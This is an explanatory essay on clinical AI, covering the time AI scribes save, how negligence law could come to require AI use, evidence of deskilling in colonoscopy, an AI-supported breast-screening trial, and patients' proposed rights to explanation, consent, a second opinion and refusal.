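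AI scribes save clinicians a fairly small amount of time. In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, 1,809 of whom got access to a scribe. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, those with access spent 16 minutes less on documentation than they otherwise would have. Their work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved about 27 minutes.

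The study compared changes among adopters with changes among their colleagues over the same period, which controls for constant differences, such as one doctor always typing faster than another. At four of the five sites, however, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe. Those who expected to gain most may have volunteered first, so reluctant doctors might save less time.

Gordon worries that health systems will use the time saved to squeeze in more patients. This had hardly happened in the study, where adopters saw about half an extra patient a week, but clinics could still do it by shortening appointments. If a clinic cut them from 20 minutes to 18 on the assumption that every doctor had a scribe, a doctor who wrote her own notes, or whose patients kept refusing the scribe, would run late all day. At present, though, a doctor without a scribe loses only minutes and can keep practicing,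 so the tools are not necessary.

Scribes also make mistakes. Gordon had a patient with advanced cancer who did not believe his diagnosis, and the scribe wrote that he had been misdiagnosed. She says scribes are also known for confusing "I do" with "I do not", which could reverse a patient's answer about chest pain. The doctor remains responsible for the note, and GPs told Digital Rights Watch that their insurers had warned them a scribe's error would be no defence.

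### How permission could become a duty

Doctors now have a legal reason to be careful with AI, but they could later have a legal reason to use it, even without new legislation. Courts decide whether a clinician was negligent by applying the standard of care, which is the level of care the law expects of a competent clinician. That standard rises as medicine improves.

Suppose trials show that a new, optional system for finding early tumours on scans detects some that radiologists miss. Those results alone do not oblige radiologists to use it. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, explains that under *Bolam*, an English case from 1957, doctors are not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did as proper. As long as many respected radiologists read scans unaided, a radiologist who does the same is fairly safe from a finding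 of negligence.

Hospitals then buy the system, trainees learn with it, and fewer experts are willing to testify that working without it is good practice. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords held that the medical opinion must also have a logical basis. Even if some radiologists still defended working without the system, a court could therefore reject their views if they had no good reason for ignoring a cheap and safe tool.

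American courts have occasionally required more care than was customary in a whole trade or profession. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tugs carried them. In 1974 the Supreme Court of Washington State held two eye doctors negligent for not giving a young woman a simple glaucoma test, even though their profession did not expect one at her age. Rulings like the second are unusual in medicine.

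Guidelines can speed up the change. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and devices are worth using. In Berz's view, if NICE recommended the system, courts could presume that a radiologist who didn't use it was negligent unless she had a good explanation.

Then a patient whose tumour went unnoticed sues. She has to prove that the radiologist fell below the standard of care and that using AI would probably have made a difference. The second is often hard to prove in medicine, but in this case the scan is on file, and an expert can run the software on it. If it marks the tumour, her case becomes much stronger. One successful claim like this could affect thousands of radiologists, because hospitals and insurers would rather require the software than defend the next claim. Some might require it before anyone sues.

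Scribes are less likely to become a legal duty in this way, because the evidence for them mostly concerns doctors' time rather than patients' health. An employer could still order doctors to use them. In the American Medical Association's survey, 85% of doctors wanted to be consulted about or responsible for the adoption of AI in their practice, which suggests such orders would be unpopular.

### Whether a better average is enough

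The legal scholar Michael Froomkin and colleagues wrote in 2019 that once machines are demonstrably better at diagnosis than people, malpractice law will require their use in some fields. Berz disagrees, arguing that a clinician is not negligent merely for declining to defer to a system that does better on average.

One of Berz's reasons is that a system can outperform the average doctor without outperforming the doctor using it. Another is that a good average can hide harm to a minority. Suppose doctors miss 20 tumours among 900 patients from the majority population and 3 among 100 patients from a group underrepresented in the training data. An AI system misses 10 in the first group and 6 in the second. Doctors who followed the system for every patient would miss 16 tumours in total instead of 23, but they would miss twice as many in the smaller group.

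Berz also argues that a doctor can't reasonably weigh a tool's risks without knowing what it is for, what data it learned from and where it fails. On this view, doctors have a duty to use an AI tool only if it has regulatory approval, endorsement by a body such as NICE, and enough transparency for clinicians to judge it. A duty to act on a particular result also requires that the doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why the system produced it.

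Once these conditions are met, Berz would expect doctors to use the system or explain why they didn't. Good reasons would include the system being unavailable, the patient being unlike those it was designed for, and the patient having refused after being properly informed, but unease alone would not be enough.

The argument about the individual doctor is weaker than it looks. A radiologist who thinks she is better than the software may be right, but she needs evidence, because many people who think they are above average are not. Transparency also can't be essential in every case. Psychiatrists prescribed lithium for decades without knowing how it worked, because trials showed that it was effective. Berz replies that drugs have to meet clearer standards than AI does. This is true of many AI products, but it would not justify ignoring one that had done well in a large randomised trial.

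Berz's conditions would delay a duty to use AI, but not prevent one. They mainly affect control by giving the decision to a public body that can consider cost, fairness and the evidence together, rather than letting it depend on the first lawsuit a hospital loses. But Berz also accepts that professional custom may replace formal endorsement as a technology becomes established. Radiologists could then acquire a duty to use AI software without anyone deciding that they should, because most of their colleagues had bought it.

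### Losing the skill to work without it

Doctors can also come to need AI because of deskilling, the loss of an ability that people no longer practice because a machine has taken it over. The best-known evidence in medicine comes from a 2025 Polish study of colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can analyze the video and draw a box around anything suspicious.

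Four Polish centres introduced such a system at the end of 2021, and their doctors then used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

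The fall in detection matters because patients whose doctors find fewer adenomas are more likely to develop bowel cancer later. Using American records, Douglas Corley and colleagues calculated in 2014 that each extra percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk.

But the study was observational, and something besides AI may have changed. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed or seen different patients. The detection rate with AI in the second period was 25.3%, which was also below the original 28.4%. AI usually raises detection, so this suggests something else was lowering it both with and without AI. Alternatively, the doctors may have become less watchful whether the AI was on or off.

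Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over 2,000 procedures. The doctors may still have been able to spot adenomas but have got used to waiting for the AI to draw a box around them. If so, they might recover after a few weeks of working unaided. A lost skill would take longer to rebuild, and a trainee who had always used AI would have no skill to recover. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year and test both groups without it at intervals, including after a break from AI.

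Even if AI caused the whole fall, patients could still be better off overall. Saeed Soleymanjahi and colleagues pooled 44 randomised trials in 2024 and found that doctors detected adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't, a gain of 8 points. If AI raises detection by 8 points when it is on and lowers it by 6 when it is off, patients gain on average as long as it is off less than 57% (8 ÷ 14) of the time. The trials and the Polish study involved different patients, so this is only a rough guide. But patients who refuse AI, or who come in on a day when it isn't working, would be worse off than if the hospital had never bought it.

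In the American Medical Association's survey, 70% of doctors were very or somewhat concerned that current students and residents would lose skills because of AI, but only 28% were that concerned about losing their own. These are opinions, and doctors may be poor judges of their own decline. Rob Hosking, who chairs a technology committee for Australian GPs, told Wisbey that junior doctors should learn to organise their thinking and take notes before they use an AI scribe. He added that doctors remember notes less readily when they didn't write them.

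### Breast screening

Refusing AI can also leave a patient worse off when clinicians have lost no skill, because the AI-supported service may be better. The best evidence comes from a Swedish breast screening trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as usual. In the other, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists then read those with the highest score and one read the rest, with the software marking suspicious areas.

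Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with AI found cancer in 6.4 women per 1,000, compared with 5.0 for usual screening. False alarms were about equally common, at 1.5% and 1.4%. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers is not necessarily good. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which come to light after a clear result and before the next screening. Results published in January 2026 showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group screened as usual. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the results established that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, which is what the trial set out to test. Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, and the two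 methods were equally good at clearing healthy women.

The trial tested one software system in one country's screening programme, and it has not shown that AI saves lives. Still, this evidence is much better than the evidence for most AI used in hospitals. The trial tested AI working with radiologists, so it does not support removing them.

If a woman refuses AI and has two radiologists read her scan instead, her chance of having a cancer found at that screening falls by about 1.4 in 1,000. She might reasonably accept that, and she would be no worse off than women were before the software arrived. But a doctor who respects her refusal should tell her about the difference. Across 100,000 women, it amounts to about 140 cancers, so a health service might reasonably make AI the default even if it lets individuals decline.

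If a screening service cuts staff because AI saves radiologists' time, it becomes harder to accommodate women who refuse AI. Suppose a service screens 10,000 women a year. Reading every woman's scans twice would take 20,000 readings, but at the trial's rate the AI-supported method needs only about 11,550. If the service keeps only enough staff for 12,000 readings, it has about 450 to spare. Each woman who refuses needs two readings instead of an average of 1.155, so the service can handle about 530 refusals, or 5% of the women. Beyond that, some women wait longer. A service that kept its radiologists and used the saved time to shorten its queues for other scans could move them back to screening if more women refused.

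### Four rights for patients

The Danish philosopher Thomas Ploug and co-authors have proposed that patients should have four rights when AI helps to diagnose or treat them. The table lists each right and what a clinic would need to honour it.

| Right | What the patient could ask for | What the clinic needs |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | An account of what the AI contributed and why | Someone who understands the result well enough to question it |
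| Consent | To be asked before the clinic uses AI on her | Something else to offer if she says no |
| Second opinion | Another assessment of the diagnosis or plan | A person or system that won't simply repeat the first answer |
| Refusal | Diagnosis and treatment planning without AI | Staff with the time and skill to do it |

Ploug and Søren Holm gave three grounds for the right to refuse in *The Right to Refuse Diagnostics and Treatment Planning by Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Doctors help patients work out what they value and act on it, which software might not do. AI systems can be biased and hard to understand. And patients may have rational worries about what AI will do to health care and society in the long run.

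The last ground is unusual because it lets a patient refuse an AI system that would be good for her. A woman might accept the one-in-700 chance because she fears that hospitals will stop training radiologists. Her refusal alone would hardly affect whether they do, but people are entitled to refuse treatment for worse reasons. It is harder to say how much other patients should give up so that she can refuse. An extra reading of one mammogram is a small burden, but keeping a team of specialists who work without AI for a few objectors could take money from people who are more seriously ill.

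A clinic with no staff able to work without the software could uphold some of the four rights better than others. It could still partly uphold the right to an explanation, because the software could show which part of a scan affected its result. But a doctor who can no longer read the scan without help could only pass the explanation on to the patient, without being able to say whether it was sound.

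Consent would become a formality, because even if the clinic asked every patient and recorded every answer, those who said no would have to leave, as in Melbourne. Such a clinic would do better to say openly that it offers only AI-assisted care, so that patients could decide whether to go there.

A second opinion would last longer because it can come from another hospital. It would be less useful if that hospital used the same software, or a different product built on the same model, because both hospitals might then miss the same tumour. A patient would need to know which system each hospital used, but none of the Australian scribe companies that Digital Rights Watch reviewed disclosed its underlying model.

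Patients could not refuse AI in practice unless someone continued to offer care without it. A law could require every clinic to offer such care, but small clinics would struggle to comply. Without any legal requirement, unaided care might survive only for patients who could pay for it privately. Hospitals could instead share the cost. For mammograms, one centre in each region could keep radiologists who regularly read without AI, and the other hospitals could send them the images of women who refuse AI.

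A right to refuse AI would also protect doctors who still work without it. If courts accept a patient's informed refusal as a good reason for not using AI, as Berz suggests, a radiologist who respects it need not fear a negligence claim for that choice. Without that protection, a hospital's lawyers might advise it to turn away patients who refuse AI.

Sharing non-AI care between hospitals works less well when the patient has to be there in person. Someone who wants a colonoscopy without AI could travel to another hospital, because the appointment can usually wait, though the trip would take time and money. An emergency department can't send its waiting patients elsewhere, so a patient who refuses the AI ranking needs a nurse on that shift who still knows how to triage without it.
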